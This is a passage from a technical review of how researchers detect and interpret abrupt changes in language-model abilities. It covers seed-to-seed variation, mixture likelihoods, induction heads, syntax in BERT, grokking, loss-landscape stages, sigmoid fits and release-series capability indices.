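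On MMLU, Wu and Lo divided the questions into ten groups. Scores on the hardest questions fell with scale and then rose. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, with the second rise starting close to the threshold. Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain distractions that models learn to follow before they learn to resist them. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't" flow from, and small models favoured the answer that would be right without the negation. For the easy questions, they suggest deep double descent, a known pattern in which larger models first overfit and then improve again.

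Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold:

1. Rank the questions by difficulty and divide them into three equal groups.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the scores on the easy group, and a second-degree polynomial to those on the hard group.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models, plus a constant correction.

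The method forecast the rise on MMLU, which a sigmoid fitted directly to accuracy missed. On an arithmetic benchmark, the sigmoid gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. These results are encouraging, but Wu and Lo had identified the thresholds by eye from data that included the larger models. A real forecaster would not know that the available models ended just before a rise. When Wu and Lo ended the training data earlier, most forecasts kept their shape, though one for MMLU failed. Forecasts were also poor with a seventh-degree polynomial for easy questions or a fourth-degree one for hard questions.

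The mirror-image curves are also weaker evidence than they look. If the overall average is flat, any group that rises must be balanced by others that fall. The difficulty ranking and the curves came from the same small models, so questions on which those models happened to do well counted as easy. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting another would remove that problem. The pattern also depends on how answers are scored. The periods of decline disappeared on arithmetic and on a set of questions in Persian when Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the right option, without dividing by the total for all options.

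### One training run at each size

The seed of a training run fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Most scaling curves use one run per size, so a difference between neighbouring sizes partly reflects their seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated small training runs many times to measure this effect.

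| Task | Seeds per setting | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers longer than those in training | 200 | Width and depth of the model |
| Count through sequences longer than those in training | 250 | Width and depth of the model |
| Answer MMLU questions | 80 | Model size and share of MMLU in the training data |
| Turn statements into questions | 80 | Depth of the model and mix of sentence types |

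In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, most runs scored either low or high, with few in between. The most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average score of those successful runs. The main exception was the increase from two layers to three, where success first became possible.

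Full training runs would have cost too much for MMLU, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU, all 80 runs scored roughly 25% or higher. The larger model did so consistently with only 10% MMLU.

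The MMLU experiment therefore mainly shows that models either relearned the answer format or did not. It provides less evidence about how models first acquire knowledge, because the rest of each network was already trained.

To turn a statement into a question in the grammar task, a model could move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or take a shortcut and move the first one. On the test sentences, a model that always followed the correct rule would score 100%, and one that always took the shortcut would score 0%. With three layers, scores clustered around 70%, so the models followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs reached 100% and some scored 0%. Adding layers made the models more consistent but didn't ensure that they learned the correct rule.

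The two groups also appeared in continuous scores. For MMLU with the 10% mixture, a test for more than one peak gave a p-value below 0.001. The distribution of the models' loss on their training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. Even when the loss is stable across seeds, a particular ability may therefore be less stable.

In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found seeds whose scores rose steadily with size and others whose scores jumped. They picked the most extreme examples from 250, so the plots show what can happen, not what is typical. Models of different sizes also have different numbers of weights to initialise, so a line joining scores from the same seed number connects unrelated runs.

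Luck alone can produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 5%, and the chance of success at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The expected score rises in a straight line, by 17 points per size. If a developer trains one model at each size, there is a 57% chance that the results form a single clean step from 5% to 90%, a 41% chance that they go back and forth, and a 2% chance that they are all the same. BIC would correctly identify the clean step, but another set of seeds could put it at a different size.

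Averages over seeds can also mislead. In the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the models became wider, while the average among successful runs kept improving. The overall average fell because, over some range of widths, wider models succeeded less often.

### A likelihood with two outcomes

The usual likelihood assumes that scores scatter around one curve. At the middle size in the example, that curve passes through 47.5%, but no run scores close to that. Increasing the noise variance does not help, because a normal distribution wide enough to cover both groups of runs still places many scores in the gap between them. One-curve models are therefore misspecified here, and comparing them by BIC can lead us to select the best of several wrong descriptions.

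A two-component mixture is a better choice. Let $y_{js}$ be the score of seed $s$ at size $x_j$, and let $\phi(y;\mu,\sigma)$ be a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$p(y_{js})=\pi(x_j)\,\phi\big(y_{js};\mu_1(x_j),\sigma_1\big)+\big[1-\pi(x_j)\big]\,\phi\big(y_{js};\mu_0,\sigma_0\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of success, $\mu_1$ the average successful score and $\mu_0$ the average failed score. The log-likelihood is the sum of $\ln p(y_{js})$ over all runs. An analyst can test whether $\pi$ or $\mu_1$ changes abruptly with size by modeling each with a smooth curve or one with a breakpoint. Scores very close to 0 or 100% need binomial or beta distributions instead of the bell curves.

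This comparison needs repeated runs. In the example with one model per size, the probability of a clean step in the middle is 20% if the chance of success rises gradually and 100% if it jumps from zero to one at that point. The difference in $-2\ln\mathcal L$ is only 3.2, before any penalty for choosing where the jump occurs. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten seeds has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which falls to about 6 with 80 seeds and 3.5 with 200.

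The fit also needs a lower limit on $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, such as the benchmark's sampling error. Otherwise one bell curve can narrow around a single score and increase the likelihood without limit. Drton and Plummer found that BIC penalises such a mixture too heavily when there is only one group.

Checkpoints require a further change, because a run that has learned a skill usually keeps it. Treating every checkpoint as a new draw from the mixture would ignore this. If each successful run makes one step of height $d$ from a starting level $a$, the likelihood is

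$$\mathcal L=\prod_s\Big[(1-\pi)\prod_i\phi(y_{si};a,\sigma)+\pi\sum_g w_g\prod_{i\le g}\phi(y_{si};a,\sigma)\prod_{i>g}\phi(y_{si};a+d,\sigma)\Big].$$

Now $y_{si}$ is the score of seed $s$ at checkpoint $i$, $\pi$ is the chance that a run ever learns the skill, and $w_g$ is the chance that a successful run learns it between checkpoints $g$ and $g+1$. Replacing each step with a logistic curve tests whether individual runs change gradually, while the spread of the $w_g$ describes how much the time of learning varies between successful runs.

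### Stable phases and unstable skills

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On a simple task, continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never did. The point in training at which runs succeeded varied widely between seeds and came earlier on average in larger models. Averaging these runs would make sharp changes in individual runs look like gradual improvement.

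Training looks much more repeatable by most broader measures. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models for *PolyPythias* and added five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, where loss spiked and performance dropped. Yet models trained from different seeds often answered individual questions differently. Their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same benchmark curve while learning to answer different questions.

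Van der Wal and colleagues also divided each run into phases. They calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as overall magnitude and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. They used five states for every model size because the BIC for five was close to the best. The table gives the average training step of each change of state and its variation across seeds, excluding the two unstable runs.

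| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
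| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the four smaller model sizes, the changes came at nearly the same steps in every run. Their timing varied much more in the largest model, even without the two unstable runs.

Consistent dates do not show that the changes were abrupt. A five-state model has to divide a gradual drift somewhere, and it will divide similar drifts in similar places. The runs also shared one learning-rate schedule, which could have made their weights change at similar times. The phases describe the models' weights rather than their abilities, so they are compatible with the large differences that Baherwani and colleagues found in when models learned a particular task.

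### How finely to divide the data

An analyst can fit one curve per question, per skill or per seed. Fitting each question separately avoids averaging over questions, but right-or-wrong scores on a single question are very noisy. Grouping questions that require the same skill is usually a better compromise, provided the analyst chooses the groups without looking at when their scores rise. Grouping questions by when their scores rise would make almost any collection of noisy curves look synchronised.

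Separate curves need not have entirely separate parameters. For skill $k$, the analyst can fit

$$f_k(t)=a_k+\frac{d_k}{1+e^{-(t-m_k)/s}},$$

with a different level, height and midpoint for each skill but a common scale $s$. The midpoints can come from a shared distribution, so that skills with few questions borrow information from the rest. The same formula works for repeated runs if $k$ stands for the seed.

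Sharing the scale $s$ across skills helps determine how wide transitions are when they are narrower than the gap between checkpoints, which a single curve cannot do. If transitions are a tenth as wide as the gap, a checkpoint will seldom fall inside any given one, but among 100 skills learned at unrelated times, about ten should be caught partway through. The chance of catching none is less than one in 30,000. If every skill still goes from its low level to its high one with no checkpoint in between, the transitions must be much narrower than the gap. This assumes that the skills have similar widths, which the analyst can check by letting $s$ vary between groups.

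Fitting many curves produces more false alarms. If noise produces an apparent break in 10% of flat curves, a search through 1,000 questions will find about 100 breaks even if nothing changed. Reporting only the most striking ones hides how many curves the analyst searched. A simple correction is to lower the prior odds of a break. If the analyst expects roughly one real break among $K$ curves, each break has to improve BIC by about an additional $2\ln K$, which is 9.2 for 100 curves and 13.8 for 1,000.

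Large jumps are still easily detected after this correction. Suppose a skill has ten questions, and its accuracy rises from 20% to 80% halfway through 20 checkpoints. With independent sampling noise, fitting a step lowers $-2\ln\mathcal L$ by about 110, far more than the combined penalty of 15.2 for 100 curves. For a rise from 40% to 60%, the step lowers it by only about 8, which exceeds the ordinary BIC penalty of 6.0 but not the combined one. When many small changes matter, the analyst can instead limit the expected share of reported breaks that are false, which misses fewer real ones.

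Both corrections require an accurate false-alarm rate for a single curve. The curves are also rarely independent. One unusually good checkpoint can raise hundreds of question scores and create hundreds of apparent breaks at the same step. Simulations should therefore include this correlation, for example by adding the same random shift to every question's score at a checkpoint. Repeating the run with another seed is a stronger check on whether a break reflects the skill or only that particular run.

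## Sudden changes in training that a second measurement confirms

Repeating a training run can show whether a break recurs, but not what happened inside the model, because the repeated run usually has the same scoring rule and learning-rate schedule. Finding a break in a second measurement from the same run, such as the model's attention patterns, is better evidence of a change inside the model.

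Suppose a run has 30 checkpoints, and both the benchmark score and an internal measurement jump once. If the two jumps were unrelated and equally likely to fall in any of the 29 gaps between checkpoints, they would share a gap only 3.4% of the time. A shared gap favours a common date by 29 to one, or 6.7 BIC points. If jumps nearly always fall within the same five early gaps, the ratio is only about five to one.

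If two measurements start to change at the same point in training, both changes could still be gradual. The shared timing also doesn't show whether one change caused the other or something else, such as a drop in the learning rate, caused both.

### Induction heads

Attention heads in a transformer select the earlier tokens that the model draws on at each position. An induction head is an attention head that copies patterns from earlier in the text. If "Kovacs Ltd" has appeared and "Kovacs" comes up again, the head attends to the token that followed "Kovacs" the first time and makes "Ltd" more likely. This normally takes two heads in different layers, because the second head uses information that the first has attached to each token about the token before it.

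Olsson and colleagues (2022) first linked these heads to a sudden change in training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, summarises their results from 34 models. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as the model's induction heads formed. In-context learning was measured as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones. It rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on.

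The one-layer models can't build the usual two-layer circuit, and they did not show the break. If the training schedule alone had caused the break, it should have appeared in them too.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* examines what determines when induction heads emerge. The researchers trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per model. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came right after the same token in the first copy. A model's score was that of its highest-scoring head.

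They compared this with three other measurements on the same sequences: how much a head's output favoured the right token, how highly the whole model ranked that token, and how often it ranked it first. In a model with 125 million parameters, all four changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly behind. Accuracy lagged because it rises only when the right token reaches first place, so moving that token from 50,257th place to second has no effect. The agreement between attention and output is good evidence of an event inside the model, though the measurements are not fully independent because they use the same test sequences.

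The emergence point is the first knot, where the first two segments meet, in the three-segment fit to each attention curve. The researchers fixed the number of segments in advance and did not test it against other numbers or a smooth curve, so the knot marks when the change happened but does not show that it was abrupt. Using the best head's score can even create a kink, because the maximum of several smooth curves has one wherever a different head becomes the highest-scoring.

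A three-segment fit also returns a knot when there was no sudden change. Models that saw only 4, 8 or 16 tokens of context at a time had nearly flat curves, and their attention scores were high simply because there were few tokens to attend to. The researchers therefore simulated random attention and found that a head needed a score above 0.72, 0.35 or 0.16 respectively to beat chance at the 1% significance level. None of these models exceeded its threshold, so they were excluded from the analysis of dates.

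Across the remaining models, the first knot depended on the batch size $B$ (the number of text sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). The fitted number of updates is

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before the knot is proportional to $B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. With larger batches, the change therefore comes after fewer updates but more tokens.

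| Change to the training run | Updates before the knot | Tokens before the knot |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the context size | 35% fewer | 30% more |

Shorter contexts also made the climb after the knot flatter. Batch size had no clear effect on the slope.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986 across 35 models, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both quantities contain the factor $BC$, which varies enormously between runs, so they would correlate fairly well even if the formula predicted the number of updates badly. In cross-validation, which is a better test, the formula usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation in models left out of the fit. This is still a strong result for a rule that uses only two settings known before training.

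Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed. The 95% interval for its exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a tenfold larger model might need about a quarter fewer updates or a third more. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier, and that the timing varied widely between seeds. The results seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different things. A head may start to attend to the right place at a predictable point in training, while some models take longer to produce the complete answer. The regularity across seeds is also less certain than the formula, because the researchers repeated only six of their configurations, with three seeds each.

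For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates. The start of the change therefore falls between Pythia's consecutive checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Model families whose first checkpoint comes after 1,000 steps would miss it altogether.

The researchers also tested for causation by changing the training text. They generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often it was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of positions repeated an earlier token, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. The repeated patterns therefore help cause the heads, which the curves alone could not have established.

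*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) makes similar use of breakpoints in transformers trained on an artificial language. Once the models had learned the language's grammar, their performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. The researchers compared this to percolation, in which a network becomes connected once it has enough links. They used percolation theory to predict how the point where improvement begins would move, and it moved as predicted.

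On a task that required unscrambling sentences, they fitted two connected lines to each curve, with a logarithmic horizontal axis. The breakpoint grew in proportion to the number of properties in the language raised to the power 1.4. Their main method, which rescales the horizontal axis until the curves coincide, gave an exponent of 1.5. Multiplying the number of properties by ten would therefore delay the break by a factor of about 25 under the first estimate and 32 under the second. Both estimates come from the same training curves, so their agreement shows mainly that the result does not depend heavily on how one locates the break. Even so, a theory that predicts how the break will move is easier to prove wrong than one that predicts only a bend.

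### Syntax in BERT

Chen and colleagues went further and interfered with the internal change. They trained three copies of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, from different seeds. In such models, some attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured this structure by checking how often the word with the most attention was the target word's grammatical parent. They measured ability with BLiMP, a benchmark where the model should prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair and guessing scores 50%.

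In every run, the loss fell steeply but not instantly, over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues dated these changes with their formula for the sharpest bend. The formula always returns a date, so a date alone is not evidence of a sudden change. The evidence is the order of the changes and their repetition across seeds. The changes were still visible with continuous scores and when plotted against the size of the weights.

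To test whether the structure mattered, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention to grammatical neighbours, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages after 100,000 steps. Each model was fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

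| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the structure suppressed throughout, neither the attention measure nor BLiMP showed a clear break, and the final BLiMP score was 0.07 lower, a difference only about twice its standard error. This suggests that the structure helps and that the sudden improvement in grammar depends on it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is too strong for the average score because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' margin over guessing. They also acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

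The penalty might also have harmed the models more generally, since their loss and GLUE scores got worse too. Penalising attention to an equal number of unrelated words would help separate this harm from the effect of losing grammatical structure. Rewarding the structure did not raise the BLiMP score, so strengthening it is not enough to improve grammar.

Another test is to change when the structure appears. Brief suppression made it appear earlier and made it larger, while longer suppression delayed and weakened it. When the break in structure moved, the break in grammar still came after it. If both breaks had simply followed the training schedule, moving one should not have moved the other. An analyst could apply this test to any pair of breaks by shifting the first in several runs, fitting both dates in each run and checking whether the second moves by a similar amount.

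Curve fitting can show that the structure came first, but not that it caused what followed, however many checkpoints there are. Comparing models without intervening in their training can also make a real cause look irrelevant. Among 25 fully trained BERT models from different seeds, those with more attention structure were no better at grammar. But all of them had already acquired the structure, so the comparison couldn't show what would have happened without it.

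Removing a component from a finished model also cannot fully replace intervening during training, because the network may depend on a part it would not have needed had it learned without it. Intervening during training avoids this problem, but it can change what else the model learns. In the BERT models, suppression produced another apparent break in the loss at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during that change.

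### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. Its performance on new examples stays poor even after it gets nearly every training example right, then improves sharply, sometimes thousands of passes through the data later.

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided grokking into phases using a model's weights rather than its accuracy. They trained a small transformer with 40 different seeds to add two numbers modulo 113. At each checkpoint they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. Van der Wal and colleagues later used the same approach to divide Pythia's training into phases.

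In this model, the state $s_t$ of checkpoint $t$ depends only on the previous one, and each of the $K$ states has its own typical weight statistics $z_t$:

$$P(s_t=j\mid s_{t-1}=i)=a_{ij},\qquad z_t\mid s_t=j\;\sim\;N(\mu_j,\Sigma_j).$$

Hu and colleagues held out 20% of the runs for validation and chose the number of states $K$ with the lowest BIC. If the covariance matrices $\Sigma_j$ are unrestricted, going from five states to six adds 130 parameters, so the penalty can be substantial. Hu and colleagues also fitted the same kind of model to other tasks, including recognizing small photographs (CIFAR-100) and handwritten digits (MNIST), and repeated the fits with a single statistic, the $L_2$ norm, which measures the overall size of the weights.

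| Task | States, 14 statistics | States, $L_2$ norm only | Do runs take different paths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | Yes |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | No |
| Finding 3 relevant bits among 40 | 6 | 13 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | No |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | No |

The number of states doesn't indicate whether learning was sudden. Hu and colleagues describe training on CIFAR-100 as smooth and say that MNIST behaves similarly, yet BIC selected five and six states for them, about as many as for modular addition. As with Pythia's phases, the states may divide up a gradual drift. The number of states also depends on what the researchers measured, since using one statistic instead of 14 raised the number on every task.

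Some sudden events also happen without a change of state. In ordinary modular addition, the network abruptly memorised the training examples while still in the first state. A change of state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an abrupt change in performance. The study's definition of a phase transition is also broad. It requires a lasting inflection in the loss, a point where the curve's bend reverses, and every S-curve has one.

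The states are more useful for comparing runs. In modular addition, runs that went straight from the first state to the one with low loss generalised sooner than those that passed through what Hu and colleagues call detour states. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in when it generalised, though Hu and colleagues say they weren't trying to forecast. This relationship is partly automatic, because a run that generalises late spends more checkpoints in the earlier states. But the paths also differed early on, when the $L_2$ norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fastest path and by 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower ones.

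Changing the training method gave stronger evidence. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a stable scale, and reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 256, the network learned modular addition about 30 times faster. The gap between memorising and generalising became much smaller, and all runs followed the same path. They also removed two stabilising features from the CIFAR-100 network, and some runs then stalled before learning. Runs on the faster path needed about 3,500 steps on average, compared with 7,300 on the slower one. A late jump may therefore be real in one run without being a property of the task.

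Hu and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who found internal measures that predict the jump in grokking. If such a measure climbs steadily while accuracy stays flat, it shows that the sudden rise in accuracy was the end of a longer process.

### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. They used the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the local minimum, then for small $\epsilon$

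$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are constants. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum and has a $\lambda$ of 0.25. A low value means that there are many ways to change the weights without affecting the loss much.

The coefficient has a close connection with BIC. In the theory behind it, a Bayesian learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest

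$$F_n\approx n\,\ell_n+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\ell_n$ the average loss in that region. Doubling this expression gives BIC with $2\lambda$ in place of the number of parameters. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a $\lambda$ that is 50 higher. The simple solution wins until there are about 54,500 examples. The odds then move from 20 to one against the complex solution to 20 to one in favour within about 660 examples, only 1.2% of the total. A gradual increase in data can thus produce an abrupt switch.

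Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because ordinary training adjusts one set of weights step by step and does not average over all possible weights. They estimated $\lambda$ at checkpoints during training by exploring weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss increased. They then lightly smoothed the curve and placed stage boundaries at its plateaus, where the slope with respect to the logarithm of training time was close to zero.

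In a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow one another, then common phrases of several tokens. Heads that attend to the previous token developed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning also improved. Other seeds gave similar stages. Researchers already knew that induction heads need previous-token heads to work, so this order suggests that the geometry follows real changes in the model.

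The stages are weaker evidence of sudden change. A boundary marks a pause in $\lambda$, and the development between two pauses can be gradual. Hoogland and colleagues expect it to be more gradual in larger models. The stages also cover all of training, so any new ability must appear in one of them. The match between abilities and stages is informative only if abilities begin or end near the boundaries more often than they would near randomly placed boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes in many measurements after dividing the run, which makes some agreement more likely. A stricter test would choose the measurements in advance and compare when they change with the boundaries in new runs.

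### Several measurements of one text

The claim in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also rests on several measurements that change together. The researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, using five seeds. At each checkpoint the model generated 30,000 tokens, each a single character. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

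The researchers report sharp bends at epochs 230 to 250, where an epoch is a pass through the training data. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The distribution of correct words also changed. The researchers measured this by counting correct words in windows of 21 words and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio, $D$, is 1 for events that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model of rare, independent events. For correct words, $D$ started near 1 and fell below it, while for incorrect words it did the opposite. The researchers interpret this exchange as a reorganisation from fragments to structured language.

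The exchange follows from the way they counted. Every word is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts in a window always add up to 21. If each word is independently correct with probability $p$, then

$$D_{\text{correct}}=\frac{21p(1-p)}{21p}=1-p,\qquad D_{\text{incorrect}}=p.$$

The ratios are 0.9 and 0.1 when 10% of words are correct, and 0.1 and 0.9 when 90% are correct. A model that steadily learned to spell would show the same reversal even if the order of its words had no structure. The researchers' other main statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, also changes with $p$.

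This arithmetic doesn't explain the brief return of $D$ towards 1 that the researchers report during the transition, or the temporary peak in incorrect words. Those features might reflect a real change in how the model builds words. But the methods include no breakpoint test or comparison with smooth curves, and the dates are less consistent than they appear in the summary. For example, the variety of correct words grew fastest over a much longer period, between steps 250 and 400.

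The training and validation losses, a more independent measurement, did not show the break. They stayed smooth, whereas BERT's loss fell steeply. This does not rule out a transition, because a smooth average loss can hide a change in a small part of what a model learns. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet connected their statistics to changes inside the model.

### What a good sigmoid fit establishes

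*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a 2025 paper, treats some emergent abilities as phase transitions that follow a sigmoid with a threshold and a sharpness. The sigmoid performed better in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities, and its predictions on new data were four times as accurate as those of a power law.

These results support the S-shape but not the physical interpretation. A benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling, and a power law cannot level off at both. A sigmoid should therefore fit better whenever the data cover enough of the range, even if the model improves steadily. The 48 comparisons also cover only 12 abilities, so they amount to fewer than 48 independent tests. A sigmoid approaches a step only as its width shrinks to zero, so a fit with a clearly measurable width is evidence of a gradual change.

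Sigmoids also fit well where nobody claims a transition. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits them to the upper range of benchmark scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute matched the fitting data about as well as a more flexible curve did, and it did better on later models. On four benchmarks, the share of later models that fell below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended share. Each curve combines many separately trained models, so its shape cannot be evidence of a sudden change during any one model's training.

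Even a straight line can fit as well as a sigmoid over a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this for models trained by reinforcement learning, with scores plotted against the logarithm of compute. The two curves diverged only beyond the fitted range, and the better predictor of later scores varied between training runs and benchmarks.

The paper also explains why a sigmoid's sharpness can mislead. Let $R_0$ be the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the sharpness and $q$ the fraction of the rise completed at compute $C$. The slope is

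$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C}=(A-R_0)\,B\,q(1-q).$$

At its midpoint, a curve with a sharpness of 4 that rises by 10 points has a slope of 10 points per unit of $\ln C$. A curve with a sharpness of 1 that rises by 80 points is twice as steep there.

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* presents two further results as support. First, after rescaling, curves from different model designs fall on a common curve that explains 94% of the variation. But any logistic curve becomes the standard one after subtracting its midpoint, dividing by its width and adjusting its floor and ceiling. If each curve was rescaled with its own fitted threshold and sharpness, the common curve shows only that all of them were roughly S-shaped. Second, a measure of data complexity explained 89% of the variation in the thresholds. This result is more informative because the relationship can be tested on new data, but it would also hold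 if harder material simply took longer to learn, with no phase transition.

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the data about equally well. *EdgeBench* considered several mechanisms for the S-curves in agents' progress over time. One was that agents improve only because they make many independent attempts, which would give a Weibull curve. This curve fitted almost as well as the logistic, so the paper compared agents that built on their earlier work with agents that made repeated fresh attempts on the same total budget. The agents that built on their earlier work did better, which counts against independent attempts as the full explanation.

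The corresponding test for a phase transition is to change the size of the system. In physics, a finite system changes smoothly, and the transition narrows as the system grows, at a rate theory can predict. For example, if the width relative to the midpoint were inversely proportional to the square root of model size, a model 100 times as large should have one-tenth the relative width. A relative width that stayed the same at every size would be evidence against a phase transition, even if a sigmoid fitted each curve well.

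## Breakpoints in the record of successive frontier models

Most of the breakpoints that analysts reported in 2025 and 2026 come from release series, which are finished models ordered by release date. Researchers can find out what a break in a single model's training curve means by retraining the model at another size or with another seed, but they can't do this with a release series.

Each point in a release series comes from a separate training run, with its own size, data and methods, and often from a different company. A jump from one model to the next doesn't show that an ability arrived suddenly during training, because the developer may have spent ten times as much on computing or held the model back for six months. Engineers can check an apparent break within a single run by saving more checkpoints around it, but they can't add models between past releases.

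Analysts usually keep only the record-holders, the models that scored higher than every earlier one. This removes small and cheap models, but it also selects for lucky scores. If the error in scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top score among five equally able models will be 1.7 points too high on average, and the top score among twenty will be 2.8 points too high. The record can rise a little faster simply because companies release more models.

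### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates each model's capability from its benchmark scores, using the S-curve method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

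Epoch's scores for past models change as it adds data. In December 2025, it gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points and GPT-5.2 152.0. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had 153.1 and GPT-5.2 had 153.3, which reversed their order although neither model had changed.

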